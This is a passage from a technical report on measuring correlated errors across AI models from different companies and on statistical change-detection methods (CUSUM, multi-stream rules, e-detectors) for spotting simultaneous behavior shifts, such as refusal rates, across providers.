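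Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity, measured by κ, rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend. This result does not show how much of the similarity at any level of accuracy comes from the mix of easy and hard questions.

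Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a monitor used one company's model to score the others, its scores would have this bias.

### Adding question difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same two leaderboards with a null model that allows questions to differ. It comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyze exams. The probability that model j gets item i right is

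P(correct) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, and a_i, the item's discrimination, is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 93% chance of answering an easy item (d = 0.5) correctly and a 31% chance on a hard one (d = −1.5). For a model of ability 0, the chances are 69% and 7%.

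The null model estimates each AI model's ability and each item's characteristics together from the table of right and wrong answers. It assumes that, given these estimates, each AI model's result on an item is independent of the others' results. Any remaining tendency for AI models to succeed or fail together is excess correlation.

To measure it, Jo and colleagues compute a residual for every answer, the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the fitted probability of a right answer. They subtract each model's average residual and then correlate the residuals of every pair of models across all items. Shared failures count more when they are surprising. If two models each had a 90% chance of answering an item correctly and both fail, each residual is −0.9 and their product is 0.81. If each had only a 20% chance, the product is 0.04, about a twentieth as much.

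They also treat each answer option as a separate item, so the 14,042 HELM questions become 56,168 items. A model gets an item right by choosing a correct option or not choosing a wrong one. A tempting wrong option becomes an item that many models get wrong, so the null model can account for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

Most pairs of models appeared positively correlated under the methods of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, and under a version of the item response model that held difficulty constant. When Jo and colleagues let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Treating each whole question as one item made little difference.

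### Why similar models can appear independent

The estimates of difficulty come from the same models whose similarity is in question, so a weakness the models share can be mistaken for a hard item. The models may therefore be less independent than they appear.

Jo and colleagues showed that the measured correlation between models depends on which other models are included. When they fitted the item response model to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between those models looked like noise, although the models probably share much of their design and training data. The correlations emerged as other companies' models were added. With only OpenAI models in the data, an item that all of them failed looked very hard, and that difficulty explained the shared failure. Once other companies' models got the item right, difficulty could no longer explain why the OpenAI models all failed it.

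A repeat of the experiment used 57 small models trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which each combine many decision trees and should make similar errors. When analyzed alone, the forests seemed uncorrelated. Their similarity appeared only after the researchers added models of two other types and 25 artificial ones whose successes were random.

In a panel of five providers, adjusting for question difficulty can hide failures that all five share. Suppose the tester adjusts by subtracting the five models' average result on each question. The five residuals then add up to zero, so if they have equal variance, the average correlation between pairs must be −0.25, whatever the models are doing. If all five began failing the same questions on the same day, the failures would just look like harder questions. An item response model is more flexible,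 but it has the same weakness when fitted to only a few models.

A richer null model doesn't solve the problem. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement, some null model accounts for all of it while treating the AI models as independent. Suppose one model copies another, and both are right on the same 80% of questions and wrong on the rest. A null model can divide the questions into two hidden types, one that both models always get right and one that both always get wrong. Within each type the outcome is fixed, so one model's result adds no information about the other's, and the two count as independent. The same construction works for any number of models, with one hidden type for each possible pattern of right and wrong answers, which means at most 32 types for five models.

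A second theorem shows that as the null model is made richer, the excess correlation between every pair of AI models shrinks to zero, provided the null model can eventually fit the data arbitrarily closely. Jo and colleagues saw this happen on both leaderboards when they increased the number of abilities given to each AI model from one to 64. A finding of no excess correlation may therefore mean only that the null model was flexible enough to absorb the correlation.

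### Choosing a null model

An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which sources of agreement count as ordinary. Jo and colleagues recommend starting with this decision and basing it on theory about how the models behave, not on which null model fits best. For instance, an analyst might treat agreement explained by differences in model ability and question difficulty as ordinary, but want to detect similarity that comes from a shared supplier. The analyst should also choose models and questions that are as varied as possible, because variety makes the estimates more stable.

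She then repeats the analysis under every null model she considers reasonable. A conclusion that holds under all of them is defensible. Otherwise, she looks for a concrete explanation of the difference. Jo and colleagues tried this with a null model that gave each AI model two abilities instead of one. On HELM, the two abilities were so closely related that they amounted to one, which closely tracked overall accuracy. The HELM models may be independent, or they may be so alike that what they share can't be detected in the data. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which seemed to match the models' developers and families. The clusters did not match strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that at least some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models is real.

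*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows how easily an artifact can look like shared knowledge. Ali gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that the same models got right or wrong together, beyond what a single ability per model would produce. Ali found such a group, but it consisted of questions with the same correct letter. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time and so appeared to know the questions whose answer was A.

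When Ali moved the options around and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four positions, most of the excess disappeared. The rest was barely significant and depended largely on two pairs of successive releases, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The test could easily have missed something subtler, because in simulations it detected a second ability half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

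Ali also found that a single model's answers to different questions became correlated if all the questions in a run shared the same worked examples or the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. A monitor should therefore avoid placing a new set of examples before all its probes each day, because the shared examples could make the answers better on some days and worse on others.

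### Free text

Most real answers are free text rather than multiple choice. To compare them, researchers usually convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity between embeddings. Unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical texts score 1.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended prompts and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Some answers shared whole phrases, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were asked to describe a line of iPhone cases and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

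That comparison is a weak test because the random pairs mostly answer different prompts. Two replies about iPhone cases will be more similar to each other than to a reply about atmospheric oxygen, whichever models wrote them. Jiang and colleagues describe the figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter null model to answers from 43 of the original models. They measured the similarity between answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 when they identified such pairs by clustering the embeddings and 0.70 when they had a language model label the idea in each text. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, which Schaeffer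 and colleagues treat as the original study's main threshold for convergence.

Some convergence remains after this test. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for different ideas. But that figure comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it does not measure extra agreement between companies. The lowest average for different models is 0.71, about the same as the stricter null model's value for two different ideas.

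The embeddings also hide some of the agreement between models. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and found that 80% used a river, compared with 90% of the answers in the original study. The models converged strongly on one idea, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Without human answers to the same prompt, nobody can tell whether the models are less varied than people.

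*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for other prompts. The study gave 23 open-weight models 390 prompts in 13 languages, taken from a public collection of chats in which volunteers had written the replies. Most prompts had about three human replies. Replies from two different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for replies from two different people. The models' replies were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. All three studies used the same embedding model, so their figures are roughly comparable, although the prompts and models differ.

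| Answers compared | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models, different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people, same prompt | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models, same prompt, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two models, same prompt | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Two models, same prompt | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |

The excess is about 0.09 when measured against human answers, but would be about 0.64 against random pairs. Part of the 0.09 may be due to length, since the models wrote about four times as much as the volunteers. Davey and colleagues checked for this by shortening the replies when they compared repeated answers from one model, and the result held, but they did not report the same check for different models. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable version of their null model for free text.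 These problems are another reason to prefer monitoring probes with short replies that a simple program can classify.

### Forecasts

Forecasting seems to avoid the problem of deciding which answers are right, because the outcomes eventually become known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors, averaged over the three pairs, was 0.77. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

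The measure itself produces much of this correlation, because the same outcome enters both errors. Suppose two people choose their forecasts at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04. Their errors will then have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between the three models. Spiro compares 0.77 with values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human values come from an earlier study, not from the same 568 questions. Computing the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative, because the outcome is then constant and only the forecasts can vary.

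*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models' forecasts directly on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 differed more. When the researchers looked for the most accurate way to combine five forecasts, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The similarity therefore affects how much each model adds to a combined forecast, but it isn't evidence of an unusual link. Good forecasters who read the same news ought to reach similar probabilities, and all the models received their background research through the same kind of pipeline.

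### Comparing each pair with its own past

Testers who monitor for synchronized shifts can avoid much of this dispute, because they only have to detect a change in agreement, not explain why it was high originally. They measure how much each pair of models agrees during a reference period and compare later measurements with that baseline. Anything the two models permanently share, such as similar training text or a tendency to treat the same prompts as sensitive, affects both the baseline and the later measurements, so it largely cancels out.

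*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared small models' errors on rough numerical estimates. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83 across questions, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Once the researchers subtracted the average for each question, repeated answers were almost uncorrelated, at between −0.01 and 0.03. The models were similar in their typical answers, which a tester can measure in advance.

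In the refusal example, two models with the same ten sensitive probes agree on 98.4% of all probes, which is 6.1 points more than the simple formula predicts. That excess is their normal level. If both refusal rates rise to 6% because both models have begun to treat the same five additional probes as sensitive, agreement falls to 97.6%, but the formula's prediction falls further, so the excess grows to 8.9 points. If the rates rise to 6% because of extra refusals scattered at random over the other 190 probes, agreement falls to 94.5% and the excess falls to 5.8 points. Raw agreement declines in both cases, but the excess grows only when the two models have begun to refuse the same new probes.

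This comparison requires a stable set of questions. Suppose the tester replaces the ten sensitive probes with twenty milder ones that each model refuses 40% of the time. Both models still average eight refusals a day, but the average number they share falls from 6.4 to 3.2, although neither model has changed. When the tester introduces new probes, she has to run them alongside the old ones long enough to establish a new normal level of agreement. She should also estimate each question's difficulty during the reference period and then keep that estimate fixed. If she re-estimates it every week, she may mistake a change that affects all the providers at once for a change in question difficulty.

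The tester also needs a record of model versions, because successive releases can differ in how much they agree with a competitor's model. More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so normal agreement may gradually rise as every company improves its products. Each new version therefore needs its own reference period with every other model on the panel. In a panel of five, one release restarts the reference period for four of the ten pairs, and the tester cannot say what is normal for those four until she has enough new data.

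## Detecting when several models change at the same time

A tester who knows what is normal for each model still has to decide each day whether the new results show a change. Suppose for now that she can see every measurement from all five providers. Statisticians call her problem quickest change detection. She wants to detect a real change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare. The methods come from factory quality control, and there appears to be no published test of the versions that monitor several data streams on several companies' AI models. The figures for the refusal example below are therefore calculations.

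### Cumulative sums

The oldest approach, which Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s, raises an alarm as soon as one observation falls outside set limits. Suppose the tester raises an alarm on any day with 18 or more refusals out of 200. If a provider's refusal rate stays at 4%, she gets a false alarm about once in 810 days. If the rate rises to 6%, she needs 17 or 18 days on average to notice, because the rule doesn't take into account high counts from earlier days.

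In 1954, E. S. Page proposed accumulating the evidence instead. His method is now called CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give it in this form:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[f1(x_t) / f0(x_t)]), starting from S_0 = 0

Here x_t is the latest observation, f0 is its probability if nothing has changed, and f1 is its probability after the change. The logarithm of f1/f0 is the log-likelihood ratio, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is positive when the observation is more probable under f1 than under f0. The tester raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold, b. The zero in the formula keeps S_t from becoming negative during a long period without change, which would delay the alarm after a real change.

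In the refusal example, f0 is a refusal rate of 4% and f1 is a rate of 6%. Each refusal adds log(0.06/0.04), or 0.405, to the total, and each answer subtracts 0.021. An ordinary day has 8 refusals and lowers the total by 0.80, while a day with 12 raises it by 0.91. A day with 14 refusals adds 1.76, but two ordinary days cancel most of that, so the total usually reaches the threshold only after several days with many refusals.

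The choice of threshold is a trade between two quantities. The average run length is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. A threshold of b guarantees an average run length of at least e^b observations. After a change, the total climbs at an average rate of I nats per observation, so the delay is roughly b/I. For the rise from 4% to 6%,

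I = 0.06 × log(0.06/0.04) + 0.94 × log(0.94/0.96) ≈ 0.0045 nats per prompt

One false alarm in 1,000 days is one in 200,000 prompts. The threshold that guarantees this is log(200,000), or 12.2. Dividing it by 0.0045 gives about 2,690 prompts, or 13 days.

If the tester counts in days instead, the threshold is log(1,000), or 6.9, and the delay is 7.6 days, even though she is monitoring the same model with the same prompts. This first-order estimate is pessimistic because e^b is only a lower bound on the run length. By a closer approximation, a threshold of about 6.5 gives one false alarm in 1,000 days, and the delay is a little over six days. Testers usually find the threshold by simulation, as Halme and Koivunen do in their comparisons.

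Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only log(10)/0.91, or about two and a half days, to the detection delay. The size of the change matters more. A rise from 4% to 5% provides only about a quarter as much information per prompt as a rise from 4% to 6%, so it takes three to four times as long to detect. A long average run length can also make an early false alarm seem less likely than it is. The waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential, so a monitor with an average run length of 1,000 days still has about a 31% chance of a false alarm in its first year.

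Page chose the method because it was easy to use and worked well, and the proof that it was optimal came later. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) judges a rule by its worst-case delay over all possible change dates and all possible earlier observations. For CUSUM, the worst moment for a change is when the total is zero. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, credits him with showing that Page's rule approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become very rare. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) proves that the rule is exactly optimal, not just in the limit.

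These proofs require independent observations and exact knowledge of f0 and f1, and the tester has neither. A busy server can push up several days' counts in a row, which makes false alarms more frequent than the formula predicts. Treating all 200 prompts alike also wastes information. Suppose the tester knows that a model refuses a certain probe 0.5% of the time, and the model begins refusing it 80% of the time. Each refusal of that probe adds log(0.80/0.005), or 5.1 nats, and two are enough for an alarm. A CUSUM on the daily total would count each one as just one extra refusal. Keeping a separate baseline for each probe is therefore worthwhile, although the tester then needs months of data to estimate a rate as low as 0.5%.

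### Adding evidence across providers

If all five providers' refusal rates rise to 6% on the same day, the tester can add their log-likelihood ratios and run one CUSUM on the total. Each round of five prompts, one to each provider, carries about 0.023 nats, five times as much as a single prompt. The first-order estimate of the delay falls from 13 days to 2.7, and the closer approximation falls from a little over six days to about 1.6. No single provider's count would stand out that quickly at 6%, which is a strong reason to monitor the five together.

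But the 2.7-day figure holds only if the tester knew in advance that all five models would change, and if their daily counts are independent when nothing is wrong. If the counts normally rise and fall together, one bad day is counted five times and false alarms become more frequent. Halme and Koivunen note that with bell-curve data, a tester who knows the usual correlations can remove them by transforming the streams before adding them together.

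The pooled CUSUM also works badly when only some providers change. If two of the five rise to 6%, they add 1.8 nats a day between them while the other three subtract 2.4. The total therefore tends to stay near zero, and the tester may wait a very long time for an alarm. She needs a rule that works without knowing which providers will be affected.

One option is to run a separate CUSUM for each provider and raise the alarm when the largest one passes a threshold. Five monitors produce about five times as many false alarms as one, so the threshold has to rise by log(5), or 1.6 nats, to compensate. This adds nearly two days to the delay in the refusal example. The maximum rule gets somewhat faster when several providers change together, because the first to reach the threshold raises the alarm, but it never combines their evidence.

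*Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) proposes adding up the separate CUSUM totals. No stream's total can fall below zero, so an unaffected provider can't cancel the evidence from an affected one. According to *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Sokolov, 2014), this sum rule is asymptotically optimal (in the limit of extremely rare false alarms) for every possible subset of affected streams, provided the streams are independent and the distributions are known. At realistic settings, the unaffected streams still add noise, which can dominate when there are many of them.

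Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, reduce this noise by assuming that each stream is affected with some probability p0. If a stream's evidence for a change is y nats, it contributes

log(1 − p0 + p0 e^y)

With p0 = 0.1, a stream with 1 nat of evidence contributes 0.16, and a stream with 8 nats contributes 5.7. The formula greatly reduces the weight of weak evidence, which is mostly noise, and keeps most of the strong evidence.

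They compared the rules in simulations with 100 streams of bell-curve data. They set each rule to give one false alarm in about 5,000 observations, then shifted the average of some streams by one standard deviation. These were the average delays, in observations:

| Streams affected, out of 100 | Maximum rule | Mei's sum rule | Mixture rule (p0 = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 31.6 |
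| 5 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The maximum rule did best only when a single stream changed. The mixture rule was best or close to it in every case, even though it assumes that 10% of streams change, which was often far from the true share. The sum rule came last when one stream changed, despite being given the exact size of the shift. Halme and Koivunen's newer comparison, also with 100 streams, found that no method was best in every case. Methods that suppress weak evidence did best when few streams changed, and methods that pool small shifts did better as more changed.

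With only five providers, the tester can use a more thorough method. There are 31 possible groups of affected providers, from each one alone to all five, and she can run a CUSUM for each. Following Halme and Koivunen, she gives each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and raises that group's threshold by log(1/weight). With equal weights, every threshold rises by log(31), or 3.4 nats. The first-order delay then goes from 2.7 to 3.4 days if all five providers change, and from 13 to 17 days if only one does. If three providers rent servers from the same company, she can give that group a larger weight to detect a fault at the company sooner. With 100 streams there would be about 10^30 groups, which is why the simpler rules exist.

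The pooled CUSUM and the 31 group CUSUMs both assume that affected providers change at the same moment. But one company might receive a faulty component on Monday and another on Thursday. Zhang and Mei consider events that reach some streams immediately and others after a delay in *Asymptotic Statistical Properties of Communication-Efficient Quickest Detection Schemes in Sensor Networks*. Mei's sum rule suits this case because each stream's CUSUM estimates its own starting date. Companies also often release an update to a few users at a time, so the average may drift instead of jumping. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) adapted the mixture rule to streams whose averages start to rise or fall gradually.

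### When the new behavior is unknown

CUSUM needs f1, a description of the behavior after the change, which the tester can seldom write in advance. Guessing the wrong size delays detection moderately. If the rate rises only to 5%, a CUSUM designed for 6% takes about 23 days to detect the change, compared with 18 for one designed for 5%. But if the tester expects an increase and refusals instead fall from 4% to 2%, every day lowers the total and the alarm sounds only by chance. A monitor that looked only for increases would have missed the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits that stopped declining to answer.

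A common remedy is to estimate the new rate from recent data and put the estimate into the formula. This works for one stream but gets harder as the streams multiply, because the tester must estimate a separate shift for each. Halme and Koivunen give a lower limit for the worst-case delay with K streams, each with its own unknown shift. Apart from a constant, the threshold of log(γ), where γ is the average run length, becomes

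log(γ) + (K/2) log log(γ)

With γ = 200,000 prompts and five providers, the second term adds 6.3 nats to the original 12.2, an increase of about half. With 100 streams, it adds 125 nats, about ten times the original.

The estimate also does nothing about an uncertain baseline. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a method that requires very little knowledge of the behavior before or after the change. It extends the idea of the imaginary gambler from Richter and colleagues' test. Each morning a new gambler arrives with $1 and starts betting that the model has changed. The bets are fair or worse as long as it hasn't. The e-detector, M_t, is the combined fortune of all the gamblers so far:

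M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1)

Here L_t is what a dollar bet on day t turns into. If nothing has changed, L_t averages at most $1, so after t days the gamblers together have on average no more than the t dollars they brought in. If the tester raises an alarm when their total reaches $1,000, they must have brought in at least $1,000 on average by then. They bring in a dollar a day, so the average run length is at least 1,000 days. This bound doesn't require an exact distribution.

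The normal refusal rate can therefore vary from day to day, as long as it stays within a limit the tester chooses. Suppose she tolerates any rate up to 4.5%. She sets the bet so that each dollar becomes $1.33 when the model refuses a prompt and $0.984 when it answers. On average, this bet breaks even at a true rate of 4.5% and loses money at any lower rate, so the guarantee on false alarms still holds. However, detection is slower. If the rate rises to 6%, the gamblers' money grows about half as fast as it would with a baseline fixed at 4%, so detection takes about twice as long.

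Each gambler can split the dollar among several bets, for instance on rates of 2%, 6% and 10%, to cover changes of unknown size and direction. Splitting it equally among eight bets lowers the logarithm of the gambler's wealth by at most log(8), or 2.1 nats, compared with putting the whole dollar on the best of them. In the refusal example, this delays detection by at most a little over two days. Shin and colleagues tried their method on the scoring record of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no game was won or lost by more than 80 points. With the threshold set at 1,000 games, the method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

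An e-detector can also track only the richest gambler's fortune, which is a form of CUSUM. Shin and colleagues warn that the $1,000 threshold can then be far too cautious. They recommend the combined fortune when the baseline drifts, because it always reaches the same threshold at least as soon.

### Watching hundreds of behaviors

Suppose the tester follows 200 behaviors at each of five providers, which makes 1,000 streams. If each stream has its own CUSUM with one false alarm every 1,000 days, she will get about one false alarm a day. Raising every threshold by log(1,000), or 6.9 nats, restores the rate of one false alarm every 1,000 days across all streams, but it delays detection of a rise from 4% to 6% at a single provider by more than seven days.

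A less drastic aim is to allow some false alarms and limit their share of all alarms, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that in continuous monitoring this rate can reach 100% for any monitor with a finite average run length. If nothing ever changes and the tester publishes a report at the first alarm, everything in that report is false, so her false discovery rate is 100% however long the alarm took.

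"Error over patience" is the error rate divided by the expected length of monitoring. If the tester wants a false discovery rate of at most 5% in any report she makes during the next 400 days, she sets the error level α to 0.05/400. She keeps an e-detector for each of her K streams and sorts their values from largest to smallest. She then finds the largest number r for which the r-th value is at least K/(αr), and reports the top r streams. With 100 streams, she can report a single stream if its value reaches 800,000, or 50 streams together if each reaches 16,000. The streams may depend on each other, as long as each e-detector's bets are still fair or unfavorable given the past data from all the streams. Allowing this dependence matters because an update that makes a model refuse more will probably also make its answers shorter.

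Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams for 400 observations. When nothing changed, detectors with no correction for the number of streams raised at least one false alarm in 97% of runs, compared with 3.1% for their method. When 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation, their method needed 77 observations to identify 80% of them. The uncorrected detectors needed 68, and a correction that held every stream to the strictest threshold needed 112. Their correction therefore added only nine observations when many streams changed together, which is the most important case for a cross-provider monitor. When only ten streams changed, it added 24, raising the number needed from 61 to 85.

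To report that a particular stream has changed, while keeping false reports rare in every possible situation, a tester provably needs enough evidence from that stream itself. Evidence that four of five providers have changed can't justify naming the fifth. Rules that only detect a change somewhere among the streams can pool evidence and are usually faster, so a tester might use a pooled rule to decide when to start an investigation and the stricter rule to decide which companies to name.

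Testing this many behaviors every day may also cost too much. Halme and Koivunen describe methods that follow one stream until its CUSUM either reaches the threshold or falls back to zero, and then move on to the next. These methods find a change efficiently, but they collect no data from the other streams in the meantime, and the tester would need that data to establish whether several providers changed together.

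### Whether the changes were simultaneous

A pooled rule can raise an alarm when only one provider has changed, so the alarm is not evidence of synchrony. If one provider's refusal rate jumps from 4% to 20%, its 40 refusals a day add nearly 13 nats to the pooled sum in one day. Five providers that all rise from 4% to 6% add the same amount in almost three days. The sum doesn't distinguish the two cases, so after any alarm the tester has to check the separate streams to see how many changed, and when.

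She then has to work out how often such a coincidence would happen by chance. The rates of unannounced changes reported earlier were about one or two per endpoint per year, but a monitor that follows hundreds of behaviors will record some change much more often. Suppose each of the five providers shows a change in 20% of weeks, independently of the others. The probability that three or more change in the same week is

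10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

By chance alone, at least three of the five providers' models would change in the same week in about 6% of weeks, or three weeks a year. At that rate, three models changing together is not by itself evidence of a common cause. All five would change together about once in 60 years. If each provider changed only 0.86 times a year, the lower of the two rates found earlier, at least three would change in the same week only about once in 450 years.

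A coincidence is much more informative when the same behavior changes at each provider. If the 20% is spread evenly over 100 behaviors, each changes at a given provider in about 0.2% of weeks, and the same behavior would change at three or more providers in the same week only about once in 2,400 years. Real changes are not spread evenly. Refusals and answer length probably change with almost every release, so these coincidences happen more often than that, and the tester should calculate the rate from each behavior's record.

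The assumption of independent timing is also doubtful, since companies tend to release models around the same conferences and in response to each other. Suppose a quarter of all weeks are busy, and each provider has a 50% chance of changing its model in a busy week and a 10% chance in any other week. The average is still 20%, but three or more providers now change their models in the same week 13% of the time instead of 6%, although no model has influenced another.

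The tester can estimate how many changes would coincide by chance without a theory of release schedules. She shifts each provider's whole list of change dates by a random number of weeks and counts the coincidences. Repeating this thousands of times shows how many to expect if the providers' calendars were unrelated. If she shifts the lists by only two or three weeks, busy seasons stay roughly in place, so she can test whether the changes coincide more closely than a shared season would explain. She should decide beforehand how close together changes must be to count as simultaneous, because with enough freedom to adjust that definition she can find a coincidence in almost any data.

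All this depends on accurate dates, but alarms lag behind the changes they detect. A large change triggers the alarm within a day and a small one after a week or more, so the alarms for two models that changed together may come far apart. The last day the provider's CUSUM was at zero is a better estimate of when the change happened, though for a rise from 4% to 6% it will typically still be off by a few days. The shift of September 3, 2024, in the election study by Cen and colleagues was easier to date because it was abrupt and the researchers queried the models almost daily.

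Two of the formulas that Xie and Siegmund compare suggest a direct test of whether streams changed on the same date. Mei's rule finds the best starting date for each stream and then adds the evidence. The pooled rule adds the evidence first and then finds the single best date for all the streams. The first total can never be smaller, and the difference between them is the evidence lost by assuming a common date. If two providers' refusal rates rose to 6% ten days apart, a common date loses about 8 nats, meaning the data are roughly 3,000 times more likely under separate dates. If the changes were two days apart, it loses only 1.6 nats, a factor of five. Separate dates always fit a little better because they can fit the noise, so the tester needs to run simulations to learn how large a loss is normal. For small changes, she can rule out synchrony when the dates are more than a week or so apart,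 but she can't distinguish the same day from the same week.

### Correlation without a change in the averages

None of these rules is designed to detect when the providers' good and bad days begin to coincide while each provider's average stays at 4%. To detect this, the tester has to measure the correlation between the providers' daily counts, which takes much longer than detecting a shift in the average.

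With five providers there are ten pairs. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, she tests each pair at 0.5%. The number of independent daily readings she needs to find a correlation of r with 80% power is approximately

n = [(2.81 + 0.84) / arctanh(r)]² + 3

The 2.81 comes from the 0.5% error rate and the 0.84 from the power. Arctanh puts correlations on a scale where they all have about the same random error. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 140 days, while 0.5 takes about 47 days and 0.1 takes more than three and a half years. If she tests 100 behaviors instead of one, detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 250 days.

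These figures apply when the normal correlation is known to be zero and each day is independent of the last. If she has to estimate the normal correlation from an earlier period of the same length, she needs about 280 days in each period. If instead each provider's count has a correlation of 0.5 with its own count the day before, 140 days of data give only as much information as about 85 independent days, so she needs nearly 240.

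If all the providers begin to change together, the tester can detect it much faster from their combined total than by testing pairs. When five independent providers each average eight refusals a day, the total averages 40 with a standard deviation of about 6. If every pair acquires a correlation of 0.3, the average stays at 40 but the standard deviation rises to about 9. The tester can detect that increase with 80% power in about 20 days, provided she already knows how much the total normally varies. She also has to check that each provider's own spread is unchanged, because a single erratic provider can make the total more variable. If only two of the five become linked, the total's standard deviation rises by just 6%, and she has to test pairs instead.

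Both tests use a fixed stretch of data. For continuous monitoring, Shin and colleagues describe an e-detector for a change from independence to dependence, with almost no assumptions about the form of either. But two AI models' refusal counts may well be correlated from the start, and a change from one level of dependence to another is harder to detect. For that case, they suggest choosing a measure of dependence and tracking it with error limits that remain valid no matter how often the tester checks.

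## Computing joint statistics from providers' private logs

The detection methods described so far assume that the tester can see every provider's figures. She can when she uses probes, because she collects the answers herself. But records of real conversations belong to the providers, which have promised their users privacy and don't want competitors to learn about their business. The providers would have to compute joint statistics while each keeps its own data, an approach known as federated analytics.

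### What logs add to probes

Logs include situations that the people designing probes didn't think of. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic's log-analysis system found a network of automated accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and the pattern was visible only across accounts. If such a network spread its requests over five providers, each would see only part of it.

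Logs are also large enough to show rare events. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, and made requests that violated its election rules in about 0.002%. If the whole sample came from the US, that would be about 25 conversations of the first kind and five of the second. With five expected, chance would produce ten or more in about 3% of weeks, so even a doubling would be fairly weak evidence of a change. In 100 million conversations, the same 0.002% would be 2,000, and a 10% rise would be more than four standard deviations.

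### From conversations to counts

A provider first has to turn text into numbers. In Clio, a language model reads each conversation and records attributes such as its topic and language. A program converts the topic descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. A second model writes a title and summary for each cluster from a sample of its topic descriptions. Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts see the clusters, their sizes and figures such as the share of each cluster's conversations that Claude refused.

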